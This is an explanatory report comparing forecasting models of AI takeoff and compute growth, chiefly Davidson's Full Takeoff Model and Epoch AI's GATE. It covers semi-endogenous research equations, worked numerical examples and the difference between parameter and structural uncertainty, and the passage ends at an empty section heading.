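# How forecasts of AI takeoff and compute growth depend on the choice of model

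## What these models forecast and how they differ

Models that forecast artificial intelligence use equations or rules to turn assumptions about inputs, such as spending on chips or the number of researchers, into estimates of how AI will develop and affect the economy. Many of them build on an idea from 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". From the 1980s onwards, computer scientists such as Ray Solomonoff expressed this feedback loop in differential equations. Economists later built models in which automated research speeds up growth.

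These models now shape expectations in research, industry and government, and their forecasts differ widely. This is partly because modellers choose different input values, partly because the equations differ, and partly because the models often forecast different things.

### Compute, capability and economic effects

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. It is the easiest of these quantities to measure because there are records of chips, electricity and spending. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of the field for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that training compute for the leading models has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Better algorithms extract more from the same chips, so many forecasters use effective compute, which is physical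 compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A laboratory that doubles its chips and halves the compute its training method needs has four times the effective compute.

There is no agreed unit for capability, meaning what AI systems can do. One popular measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability. Other forecasters estimate the date of a milestone, and their estimates depend heavily on how the milestone is worded. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for an even chance of machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for an even chance of the full automation of labour.

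A forecast of takeoff speed is also a capability forecast. It estimates how long AI takes to pass from one capability level to a much higher one, so it has to state both levels. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured from human-level AI to superintelligence and called anything from minutes to days "fast". Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, instead defined a slow takeoff by economic output, as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures from an "Automated Coder", an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the group's figure of 1.5 years for that period at full speed. Such figures are very uncertain. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*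 (2026), the group's published medians range from 9 to 18 months, and its 90th percentiles from 3.6 to 15.5 years.

Of the effects these models forecast, the furthest removed from AI research are economic, such as changes in output, wages, employment and the share of income that goes to workers. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) collects forecasts that include growth of 30% a year by the end of this decade, growth rising from 2% to 18% a year as automation proceeds over two decades, and a 7% gain in world output over ten years, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth.

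A forecast of one of these quantities does not apply to the others. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, and Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work until 2045 could both be right. Software spreads faster than electric motors did, so the lag for electrification is a weak guide to the lag for AI. The lag for AI still has to be modeled, because a capability forecast alone does not include it.

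### Five ways to build a model

Trend extrapolation is the simplest method. The forecaster assumes that a past trend will continue, fits a curve to the data, and reads off the date at which the curve reaches some level. Between 2019 and 2025, for example, the 50% time horizon of leading AI systems doubled about every seven months. Sarma and colleagues note that the long-run trend would bring week-long software projects within reach in the late 2020s, while the faster recent trend would do so in late 2026 or early 2027. The method doesn't model the causes of the trend, such as money and chips, so it cannot predict when a shortage of either would slow progress or when a breakthrough would speed it up.

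A growth model calculates the path of output from a mechanism rather than a curve. The modeller writes an equation for how capital, labour and technology combine into output, and adds rules for how each input accumulates. The result depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of this literature, considers an economy in which machines replace workers perfectly and output equals AK + BL, where K is capital, L is labour, and A and B are their productivities. Machines then build more machines, and output grows exponentially even if technology does not improve.

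They also add land, whose supply is fixed. Long-run growth then equals the rate of technological progress divided by one minus capital's share of income. With a capital share of 33%, each percentage point of technological progress yields about 1.5 points of growth; if automation raises the share to 95%, it yields 20 points. Simple growth models usually take the saving rate as given and treat the whole economy as one producer, so they leave out how investors respond to their expectations and how industries differ.

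An optimal growth model may use identical production equations, but a planner or household with foresight chooses investment to maximise the value of consumption over time. The modeller therefore calculates saving instead of assuming it. This matters for AI because investors who expect enormous returns from automation might build data centres years in advance, or might feel so rich that they save less. Trammell and Korinek examined whether lower saving could prevent ever-faster growth when machines replace workers perfectly and keep improving. They found that it could, but only if people's willingness to give up present for future consumption kept falling fast enough as they grew richer. The approach assumes an implausibly well-informed decision-maker, and its basic version leaves out panics, rivalries between laboratories and forecasting errors.

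General equilibrium models cover many markets at once. The modeller describes the industries, households and perhaps countries that trade with one another, then finds the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. The results are wages, prices and output by sector. An example from Trammell and Korinek shows why prices and the movement of capital matter. Suppose robots alone can make the same goods as workers with equipment. When robots become more efficient, investors move capital from equipment to robots, which leaves workers with less equipment and makes them less productive. If equipment earns a third of income in the workers' sector, wages rise only if labour productivity there grows more than half as fast as robot efficiency. These models commonly treat AI progress as an assumption rather than explaining it. Because they require every market to clear, they also exclude involuntary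 unemployment unless the modeller adds a reason for it.

Agent-based models drop that requirement. The modeller gives many firms, workers or AI systems rules of behaviour, such as hiring when orders rise or copying a more profitable rival, then runs the simulation and adds up the results. Shortages, bankruptcies and long spells of unemployment can emerge without anyone writing them into an equation for the whole economy. Sarma and colleagues suggest that such simulations may help people think about breaks from trend. The drawback is that agents need not be consistent or look ahead, and the modeller must choose from a great many plausible rules.

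Actual models mix these elements. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, combines a compute-based model of AI development with an economic growth model that calculates investment rather than assuming it. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) uses many of the same mechanisms.

### The equation behind many takeoff models

One part of that shared machinery is a formula for research. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model, one in which research produces ideas but each further idea takes more research than the last. Its central equation is

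dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. In work on AI, A usually stands for the efficiency of algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires. One simple yardstick is the training needed to match the language model GPT-2. By that measure, efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

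L is the amount of research labour, and δ converts it into progress. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. With λ = 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the speed of progress by only 41%.

The exponent β, which is greater than 0, makes ideas harder to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δ L^λ A^(−β). If β = 0.5 and technology improves fourfold, the same researchers achieve half the previous growth rate. A fixed number of researchers therefore cannot sustain even exponential growth. In Jones's account, growth continued because the number of researchers kept rising. If that number grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at (λ/β)n.

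The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, r, and is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, technology doubles one and a half times for each doubling of effort.

Now let AI do the research. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the substitution that recent models use. If A measures how efficiently AI systems turn compute into work, the supply of research labour is compute times efficiency, L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

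dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With compute fixed, everything in front of A is a constant k, and the equation reduces to dA/dt = kA^p, where the growth exponent p equals 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential if p = 1. As technology advances, the growth rate falls if p is below 1 and rises if p is above 1, in which case A reaches infinity at a finite date. Growth is therefore explosive exactly when λ exceeds β, or r > 1. This means better AI must add research labour faster than ideas become harder to find.

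The papers use the letter r for different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent, here called p, while others use it for λ/β, as this report does. Both equal 1 at the threshold between slowing and accelerating growth, which makes them easy to confuse, but away from that threshold their values differ, because p = 1 + β(r − 1). With β = 0.4, returns to research of 1.5 give an exponent of only 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues call p the total elasticity of improvements with respect to A, meaning the percentage rise in dA/dt when A rises by 1%.

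Their version also separates algorithmic efficiency from AI capability, a distinction the substitution hides. The total elasticity then has two parts: the direct effect of existing ideas on new ones, plus the effect of better algorithms on capability multiplied by the effect of capability on research. The simple equation sets these three effects at 1 − β, 1 and λ, but any of them could change. If experiments need scarce chips that more capable AI cannot replace, or if people must still do some of the work, the contribution of capability shrinks as AI advances, and growth that accelerates for a while can slow down again.

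Ord points out another limitation, which is that an equation about efficiency describes a growing workforce of AI researchers but leaves out the possibility that each becomes more intelligent. He therefore regards it as something of a lower bound. He also does not think anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. Some constraint that the model leaves out must limit growth before the date marked by the vertical line on the graph.

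### A worked example

The forecast depends heavily on the exponent p, which is hard to measure. If dA/dt = A^p, with time in years and A starting at 1, then reaching a level A takes (A^(1−p) − 1)/(1 − p) years for any p other than 1, and ln A years for p = 1. These formulas come from adding up the time that each small improvement takes.

| Growth exponent p | A after 1 year | A after 5 years | Years to a thousandfold gain | Years to a millionfold gain |
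|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 32 | 14.9 | 74.2 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 148 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 1.2 | 3.1 | infinite | 3.7 | 4.7 |

After a year, the slowest path is about 8% below the exponential and the fastest about 12% above it, so they would be hard to distinguish in noisy data. Yet the thousandfold gain takes four times as long on the slowest path as on the fastest, and a millionfold gain takes about sixteen times as long. A forecaster with only the first year of data will find that all three curves fit, and must choose between them based on theory, evidence from other technologies, or personal preference.

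With the same formula, confusing the two meanings of r leads to a wrong forecast. If returns to research are 1.5 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and a thousandfold gain takes 3.7 years. Someone who mistakenly used 1.5 as the exponent would forecast 1.9 years.

### Doubt about numbers and doubt about equations

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the numbers that go into a model, while structural uncertainty is doubt about which equations or rules describe the process. If Jones's equation is right but nobody knows β, the uncertainty is about a parameter, and a modeller can account for it by running the model thousands of times with different values. But the modeller can't learn from those runs whether research also needs a scarce input that the equation leaves out.

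The boundary between a structural choice and a parameter depends on how a modeller writes the problem. Someone who fits an exponential to AI progress has fixed p at 1, and no value of the growth rate k will produce the slowest or fastest path in the table. Writing A^p and leaving p open turns that structural choice into a parameter, but the form A^p is also a structural choice. Ord gives the example dA/dt = A log A, which produces growth faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. No value of p reproduces this behaviour, so a modeller who considers only the A^p family will wrongly conclude that growth faster than exponential must reach infinity at a finite date.

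A forecast's published range can mislead. A range produced by varying one model's inputs covers only the uncertainty about those inputs, assuming the model's structure is right. Finding out how much the structure affects the forecast requires comparing at least two models.

### Comparing models on the same inputs

Climate economists have long dealt with this problem. They forecast emissions, warming and economic damage with integrated assessment models, which link an economy to a climate system, and the modelling teams disagree about how to represent both. They address this with model intercomparison projects. Fujimori, Krey and colleagues (2025) describe the usual procedure in *Towards an open model intercomparison platform for integrated assessment models scenarios*. Organisers write a protocol that sets the question, the scenarios to run and the variables to report. Each team runs its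 own model under the protocol and submits the results, which the organisers assess and publish. Recent projects also check whether the output matches historical records and whether the parts add up to the totals.

The practice grew out of Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum, whose first study appeared in 1977. Such projects now produce most of the field's scenarios, including 937 of the 1,336 in the last full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. If models with different structures agree on a finding, it probably does not depend on one team's assumptions, and the spread in results where they disagree gives a rough idea of structural uncertainty. For example, *The importance of understanding differences in climate policy scenario outcomes*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, shows large cuts in fossil fuel use in every model that meets the Paris climate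 goals, but a mix of wind, solar and other renewable sources that varies between models.

Agreement among models is limited evidence because modellers learn from one another and can make the same mistake. Fujimori and colleagues worry in particular that European teams supply too many of the scenarios.

*Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, by Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues, compares the two sorts of uncertainty. The researchers took six models, including growth, optimal growth and general equilibrium models, and changed three inputs in each by the same amounts: population growth, the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined), and the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide eventually causes. Each modelling team kept its own baseline. The researchers then fitted a simple formula to each model's results and used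 it to approximate a million runs per model without the computation those runs would have required.

They concluded that the three inputs mattered more than the differences between models. Median warming by 2100 ranged only from 3.6 to 4.2 °C across the six models. The models differed much more on the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide and one of the outputs most relevant to policy. Of the three models that could calculate it, one gave a figure about ten times lower than the other two because it used a different equation for climate damage.

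Applying the main conclusion to AI would be rash. The six climate models started from similar estimates of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Their outputs also changed smoothly with their inputs, so simple formulas could approximate them. The outputs of an AI research model don't necessarily change smoothly. In the worked example, raising p from 1 to 1.2 changes the five-year forecast from 148 to infinity.

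No published study appears to have done for AI takeoff models what Gillingham and colleagues did for climate. Sarma and colleagues found that neither Davidson's model nor an influential earlier one by Ajeya Cotra, which estimated when training compute would suffice for human-level AI, had undergone systematic independent replication. They called for competing models with different structures, and for a common record of what each assumes. (Language models drafted most of their survey and the RAND team checked it; they do not present it as a systematic review.)

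A shared protocol for comparing these models would be awkward to write because they measure different things. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes Davidson's model and GATE as measuring the gap in effective compute between the automation of 20% and of 100% of research tasks, whereas the project's own model measures takeoff between two named kinds of AI system. An economist's model may include neither kind of milestone and report only economic output and wages. Before anyone could run these models on the same inputs, their builders would have to agree on a result that all of them can produce. Until then, the best evidence on how a model's structure affects its forecasts comes from narrower comparisons, in which modellers replaced equations in their own models or fitted several curves to the same data.

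## Compute spending assumed or optimised: the Full Takeoff Model and GATE

The Full Takeoff Model and GATE allow an imperfect comparison of this sort. Both assume that AI can do more of the economy's tasks as developers train it with more effective compute. In the Full Takeoff Model, Davidson set in advance how fast spending on AI would grow, whereas GATE is an optimal growth model in which a planner with foresight chooses how much to spend.

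### The training requirement and the gap

Davidson started from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", which used the human brain and its evolution as yardsticks for how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. Researchers count this computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. In his report on the Full Takeoff Model, published by the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson's median estimate is that, with 2020 algorithms, it would take 1e36 FLOP (a 1 followed by 36 zeros) to train an AI able to do all cognitive work. When the report came out, developers had already completed a training run of about 3e24 FLOP, some 300 billion times smaller. Better algorithms count as extra effective compute, so developers could close this gap with fewer than 300 billion times as many chips.

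Takeoff in this model starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. It defines a task as "readily" automatable if firms could profitably hand it to AI within a year of making this a priority. There must also be enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. The measure does not depend on whether firms actually replace anyone.

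The 20% starting point is a compromise, because an isolated success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy. Workers receive about half of the world's output of roughly $100 trillion, so AI that could do 20% of their work would be worth about $10 trillion a year.

Davidson calls the increase in effective compute needed to go from 20% to full automation the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is a factor of 10,000, but he finds anything from 10 to 100 million plausible. The evidence is thin. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough to go from 20% to full automation, which would make the gap a factor of about 100,000. Comparing brain sizes gives a smaller estimate. A brain 10% larger seems to go with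 about five extra IQ points, and the gap would be a factor of about 100 if that relationship held for a brain ten times the size, which is a very strong assumption. But this comparison treats intelligence as a single scale. AI may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, in which case it could automate the first 20% long before the rest.

### An assumed path for spending

To cross the gap, developers have to increase the effective compute in the largest training run, which equals

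software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rates of these factors add up, so the model needs a forecast for each. In the Open Philanthropy report, the forecasts depend on a moment called "wake-up", when investors and governments grasp what AI is worth. Davidson assumes this happens when AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, or about $3 trillion of work a year. Inputs to hardware research grow by about 4% a year before wake-up and 17% a year after it. Labour in software research grows by about 20% a year before and 25% after. After wake-up, developers also begin each year to triple the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run, until it reaches a cap, and total spending on chips doubles roughly every three years.

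Davidson based these rates on past growth in the chip industry, the time it takes to build a chip factory, wartime munitions production, and American defence and space research after the Second World War. Nobody in the model weighs the cost of a chip against the profit it might bring. Davidson himself calls the investment assumptions "hacky".

A semi-endogenous growth equation then converts research spending into hardware and software progress. From historical data, Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles FLOP per dollar about five times and software efficiency about 1.25 times. These numbers of doublings are the returns to research, r. The software figure is close to 1, the threshold for accelerating progress, and rests on what he calls a shaky estimate of past spending, so a modest error could mean that the true value is below 1.

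A boom in research spending improves hardware only slowly, because progress depends on cumulative spending. If the growth of annual spending jumps from 5% to 17%, the growth of cumulative spending takes about eight years to pass 10%. Devoting a larger share of chips to one training run works much faster, since tripling the share every year gives a tenfold increase in just over two years, but the share soon reaches its cap. In a simple calculation with a 10,000-fold gap, the rising share covers a factor of 10, and the remaining factor of 1,000 takes about eight years at 0.4 orders of magnitude per year.

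### AI's contribution to its own progress

That calculation leaves out the work that AI does during takeoff. Suppose AI takes over half of all tasks. People can move to the other half, so each remaining task gets twice as many workers, and if AI merely keeps up on its own tasks, output doubles. With more AI labour, output keeps rising until the shortage of people holds it back. In general, automating a share x of tasks multiplies output by something between

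1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Here ρ is negative, and the further it is below zero, the harder it is to make up for a shortage in one task with more of another. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. Automating 20% of tasks then raises output by a factor of 1.25 to 2, automating half by a factor of 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters by a factor of 4 to 64.

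The same arithmetic applies to research. AI that can do half of the tasks in hardware or software research at least doubles the pace of progress until ideas become harder to find. The full model limits these gains because machines and buildings do some jobs that neither people nor AI can do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI with no new equipment could raise world output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the limit is the number of chips available for experiments.

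At each step, the simulation calculates the effective compute in the largest training run, looks up which tasks AI can do at that level, and updates output, research and spending. According to the Open Philanthropy report, takeoff in Davidson's best-guess scenario lasts about 12 years if people do all the work and about 5 years if AI contributes. The 12-year figure includes some bottlenecks that the simple calculation omits. Both figures assume the same gap, so the difference comes from the structure of the model.

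### The forecasts and what moves them

Davidson and Epoch AI, which programmed the model, ran 10,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range between a cautious and an aggressive value. They redrew combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Then they repeated the exercise with a median training requirement of about 1e31 FLOP instead of 1e36, because some researchers consider Davidson's figure far too high. The Open Philanthropy report gives these results:

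| Forecast | Median requirement of 1e36 FLOP | Median requirement of 1e31 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of cognitive tasks, median | 2043 | 2033 |
| Full automation, 10th to 90th percentile | 2029 to 2100 or later | 2027 to 2054 |
| Takeoff in the whole economy, median | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Takeoff in the whole economy, 10th to 90th percentile | 0.8 to 12.5 years | 0.5 to 6.1 years |
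| Takeoff in AI research alone, median | 4.3 years | 3.7 years |

The takeoff figures cover only simulations in which full automation happens by 2100. Cutting the requirement 100,000-fold brings full automation forward by almost ten years and shortens takeoff by about 40%. The gap can't be larger than the distance from current AI to full automation, so a lower requirement reduces the maximum gap. Developers would also start to cross the gap while the largest training run still used a small share of the world's chips, so they could scale up quickly by using more of them.

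Davidson also moved each input from its cautious to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the size of the gap, the penalty for having many researchers work in parallel, and the returns to software research. The growth of investment isn't among the seven inputs he lists as most important. This is striking because investment has the weakest foundation of any part of the model, but the test covered only spending paths he considered reasonable.

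His personal forecast has the same median as the simulations, about 3 years, but a wider spread. He puts a 10% chance on takeoff lasting less than 0.3 years and another 10% on more than 20 years. He widened the spread by judgment, as a rough correction for structural uncertainty, because the equations cannot produce sudden jumps in ability or delays in deploying AI.

### Why harder tasks can bring the boom forward

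Counterintuitively, assuming that the hardest cognitive tasks are harder to automate can make the model forecast an earlier wake-up. Suppose a forecaster raises the training requirement a thousandfold, from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP, but still thinks that automating the easiest 20% of tasks takes 1e32. She must then widen the gap from 10,000 to 10 million, and the model forecasts wake-up about two and a half years earlier than before.

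Critics of the model traced this to a shortcut in its code. The model requires a compute figure for each level of automation, but the user enters only the training requirement and the gap. The code calculates the other figures by dividing the training requirement by powers of the gap: the gap itself for 20% automation, the gap to the power 8.5/7 for 10%, and the gap to the power 9.5/7 for 5%. A wider gap therefore lowers the compute required for 5% and 10% automation as well as for 20%. In this example, the compute for 5% automation falls from 3.7e30 to 3.2e29 FLOP, so AI reaches 6% automation sooner and investors wake up sooner.

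If the code instead ties the lower levels to the 20% level, the forecaster's change of mind has no effect on wake-up, and takeoff lasts 11 years rather than 8.6. This shortcut also distorts the opposite case, in which an algorithmic trick lets AI that can do 20% of tasks do the rest with almost no extra compute. In the original code, this assumption delays wake-up by three years and brings full automation forward by a little over one year. In the altered code, wake-up doesn't move and full automation comes 3.4 years sooner.

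Davidson answers that if tasks above 20% lie close together in difficulty, those below 20% probably do too. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but it fits badly with his own expectation that the distance from about 1% to 20% automation, measured in factors of ten, is at least as great as the distance from 20% to 100%. The code makes the entire distance from zero to 20% half the distance from 20% to 100%. The 10,000 simulations varied the gap but kept this ratio fixed.

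Critics also raise a broader objection to one of Davidson's main conclusions, that for a given training requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier full automation. The model implies this because a wide gap puts moderately capable AI within reach sooner, and that AI then speeds up research. They argue that the inputs may not be independent in reality, since whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate may also make AI a poor substitute for human researchers. If a user widens the gap to 10 million, lowers ρ in research from −0.5 to −1.25, and no longer lets AI make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer, the same model produces a slower takeoff and later full automation.

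### How GATE turns money into automation

Epoch AI built *GATE* from three modules. The first turns investment in chips, hardware research and software research into effective compute. Hardware and software efficiency each follow Jones's equation, with research spending in place of the number of researchers. Better algorithms make every existing chip more useful, whereas better chip designs improve only new purchases. About 30% of the stock of chips wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Efficiency gains slow as they approach physical limits, and heat from the chips eventually caps total usable compute.

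The planner can't buy unlimited chips at once because of adjustment costs. Factories take years to build, and suppliers of specialised equipment can't expand overnight. Let g be the compute bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The average price of that compute is then

((1 + ag)^χ − 1) / (χag)

times the normal price. The parameter a determines how soon bottlenecks appear, and χ, which Epoch sets above 2, determines how fast they get worse. Take a = 1 and χ = 3 as an illustration. Adding 10% to the stock costs about 10% more per chip than usual. Adding 100% costs 2.3 times the usual price, and adding 400% costs about ten times the usual price.

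The second module links compute to the automation of tasks. Automation stays at a low initial level until effective compute comes within a set factor of the training requirement, then rises by equal amounts with each tenfold increase. If the gap is a factor of 10,000, each tenfold increase automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start. More computation while the AI is running can also make up for a smaller training run. In Epoch's example, 100 times as much has the same effect as a training run ten times the size. The planner divides compute between training and running "digital workers". The number of these workers on any task is the compute assigned to it divided by the compute that one worker needs.

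In the third module, human and digital workers combine with machines, buildings and fixed resources such as land to produce output. As in the Full Takeoff Model, low output on some tasks limits the gains from doing more of others. GATE's default ρ is −0.65, which makes this bottleneck slightly tighter than Davidson's. By the formula given earlier, automating half of all tasks can multiply the economy's effective labour by at most 5.8, compared with 8 when ρ is −0.5.

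### A planner who knows what is coming

Each year, the planner in *GATE* divides output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, and divides compute between training AI and running it. No formula gives the best plan, so a program searches for one covering about 160 years, of which users see the first 80. The program starts with a guess for every decision and calculates the value of the resulting consumption. It then keeps adjusting the decisions in whichever direction raises that value until it finds no further improvement.

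The search can fail. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a model with more than forty parameters, a clunky solver, and add-ons that can make the simulation especially unstable. Epoch AI's documentation advises users who get strange results to change the settings slightly and check whether the forecast changes a lot. If it does, the cause may be a failed search rather than the economics.

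Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output, and the economy grows by 23% in 2027. Annual growth can exceed 20% once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30%, the usual definition of explosive growth, when AI has automated 50% to 70%.

The launch article for *GATE* gives a slightly lower starting figure of 20% of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year, and suggests that investment in compute alone may exceed 10% of output. Even with modest returns to research, the simulated economy accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. While automation proceeds, growth is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3% a year.

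The initial spending is so high because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and the planner knows for certain that AI will eventually be able to do all of their work. Bringing that date forward by even a year is therefore worth a huge sacrifice. Optimisation changes the timing of compute growth as well as its amount. The planner invests in chips and factories before AI produces much of value, whereas in Davidson's model the surge begins only once AI can do 6% of tasks.

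Few people take the default growth path literally. Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* found it just as hard to believe. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a table of published estimates, lists a growth effect of 30% for GATE, 0.25% to 0.6% for an OECD study and 0.29% for a European Central Bank study.

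### Three ways to restrain the planner

Epoch AI suspected that the default results were too aggressive and added three optional features. One accounts for under-investment in research. Firms spend less on research than would be best for society because competitors learn from their discoveries, so the firm that makes a discovery rarely captures its full value. GATE represents this with a planner that always underestimates the returns to research by a fixed factor. When Potlogea and Ho set the factor at 10, AI investment in 2025 barely changed, probably because the feature affects only research, while much of the planner's money goes on chips.

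Uncertainty has a larger effect. In this variant, the planner assigns a 50% chance that AI will stall after automating 30% of tasks, and learns whether it will only when AI reaches that point. Together with the underestimate of research, this reduces initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. AI never stalls in the simulation, so the add-on covers investors' doubts about full automation but not the possibility that those doubts are correct.

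The remaining add-on limits each worker to one task, so workers can't move when AI takes theirs over. By default, they move at once to tasks that still need people, which eases the bottleneck. Potlogea and Ho ran all three add-ons together and found growth of 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth that East Asian economies achieved in the twentieth century. Growth still became explosive around full automation. They didn't separate the add-ons' effects on growth, so it isn't clear which slowed it most.

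### Planned and actual spending

Actual spending is far below the planner's. According to Epoch's launch article for *GATE*, 10% of world output is about 50 times the level of compute investment in early 2025, which implies that the world was then spending around 0.2% of its output on compute, or some $200 billion a year. The planner's total for AI in 2025 is more than a hundred times that. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments to date, came to $500 billion. Even if OpenAI and its partners spent all of it in 2026, that would be only 2% of what the planner invests in 2025.

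Potlogea and Ho see this partly as evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also acknowledge that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see, and list other possible causes, such as expected regulation, taxes on exceptional profits, and doubts about the cost of automating physical work. Their add-ons explain little of the difference, since 15% of world output is still many times actual spending.

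The case for under-investment is weakened by the differences between the planner's choice and an investor's. The planner receives every benefit of automation, including those that would go to customers and competitors, and has no rival who might build the same system first. The planner also doesn't need to buy robots, because GATE assumes that AI without a body can replace workers in every task. An investor without these advantages could share the planner's view of the technology and still spend far less. The comparison with actual spending is therefore better evidence against using the planner's choices as a forecast than for the claim that firms are making a mistake.

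### How much of the difference comes from investment

According to the AI Futures Project, the Full Takeoff Model originally forecast human-level AI in 2040 under Davidson's own settings. This is slightly earlier than the simulations' median of 2043 and his best-guess run's 2044. The 2040 forecast probably includes the option of letting AI think longer instead of doing a bigger training run, which he found makes the date about five years earlier. With GATE's median settings, the date is 2034.

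| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed | Training requirement, gap, returns to research, growth of spending before and after wake-up | Training requirement, gap, returns to research, adjustment costs, the planner's patience and aversion to risk |
| Calculated | Software, hardware, largest training run, automation, world output | The same, plus total investment and how the planner divides it |
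| When spending surges | After AI can do 6% of tasks | Immediately |
| How AI speeds up AI research | AI does research tasks, and a larger economy pays for more compute | A larger economy pays for more research and compute |
| Full automation, original forecast | About 2040 | 2034 |
| Full automation, updated inputs | Late 2020s or early 2030s | No updated forecast |

Updating the Full Takeoff Model's inputs changes its forecast more than switching to GATE does. Compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson and Epoch had expected, and the AI Futures Project reports that accounting for this moves the model's median to the late 2020s or early 2030s (last row of the table). This shifts the forecast by roughly a decade without changing the equations, whereas the two models originally differed by six years. The Full Takeoff Model now gives the earlier date for full automation despite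 its far lower spending, so it would be a mistake to attribute the original six-year gap to optimised investment.

There is some evidence on the size of the investment effect alone. In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson compares his model with Cotra's, which has spending on the largest training run grow by only 3% a year after it reaches about $200 billion. He attributes about two years of the difference between their forecasts to his faster growth in spending, and about six years to the work that AI does before full automation. (Other changes pushed his forecast the other way.)

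A rough calculation gives a similar figure for GATE. At constant prices, fifty times the spending buys fifty times the compute, or 1.7 orders of magnitude. Davidson estimates that human investment alone adds 0.4 to 0.7 orders of magnitude each year, so a one-off jump of that size would bring the date forward by two and a half to four years. Adjustment costs would reduce this figure, and extra research would increase it. Investment could therefore explain a good part of the original six-year difference, though the date moves surprisingly little for such a large change in spending.

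Other differences between the models are hard to separate from this one. In the Full Takeoff Model, AI does research directly, whereas in GATE, research depends on money and AI contributes by making the economy richer. Potlogea and Ho note that GATE therefore can't produce the kind of software intelligence explosion people usually describe unless the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year. Replacing the Full Takeoff Model with GATE adds an enormous amount of investment, which should bring full automation forward, and removes direct research by AI, which should push it back. The six-year difference is the net effect of these and other changes, which partly offset each other.

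Optimising spending also limits what else the model can include. Epoch AI left growth in total factor productivity out of *GATE* partly because AI that improved technology in general could make consumption grow without bound, and it is hard to choose the best plan when several have infinite value. A modeller who assumes a spending path doesn't have this problem.

The gap also has different start and end points in the two models. Davidson measures it from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks alone, while GATE includes all labour and starts from the point at which automation first rises above its initial level. A gap of the same size therefore covers a different range of automation in each model.

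A cleaner test would replace the planner's choices in GATE with Davidson's spending path and keep every other equation the same. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

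## Compute forecasts and what follows if growth slows

Davidson assumed a path for spending on AI, while GATE calculates an optimal one. Other forecasters predict compute directly, by extending past growth or by estimating either physical limits, such as power and chips, or how much compute investors can pay for. Their forecasts for 2030 differ by roughly a factor of ten.

### Extending the trend

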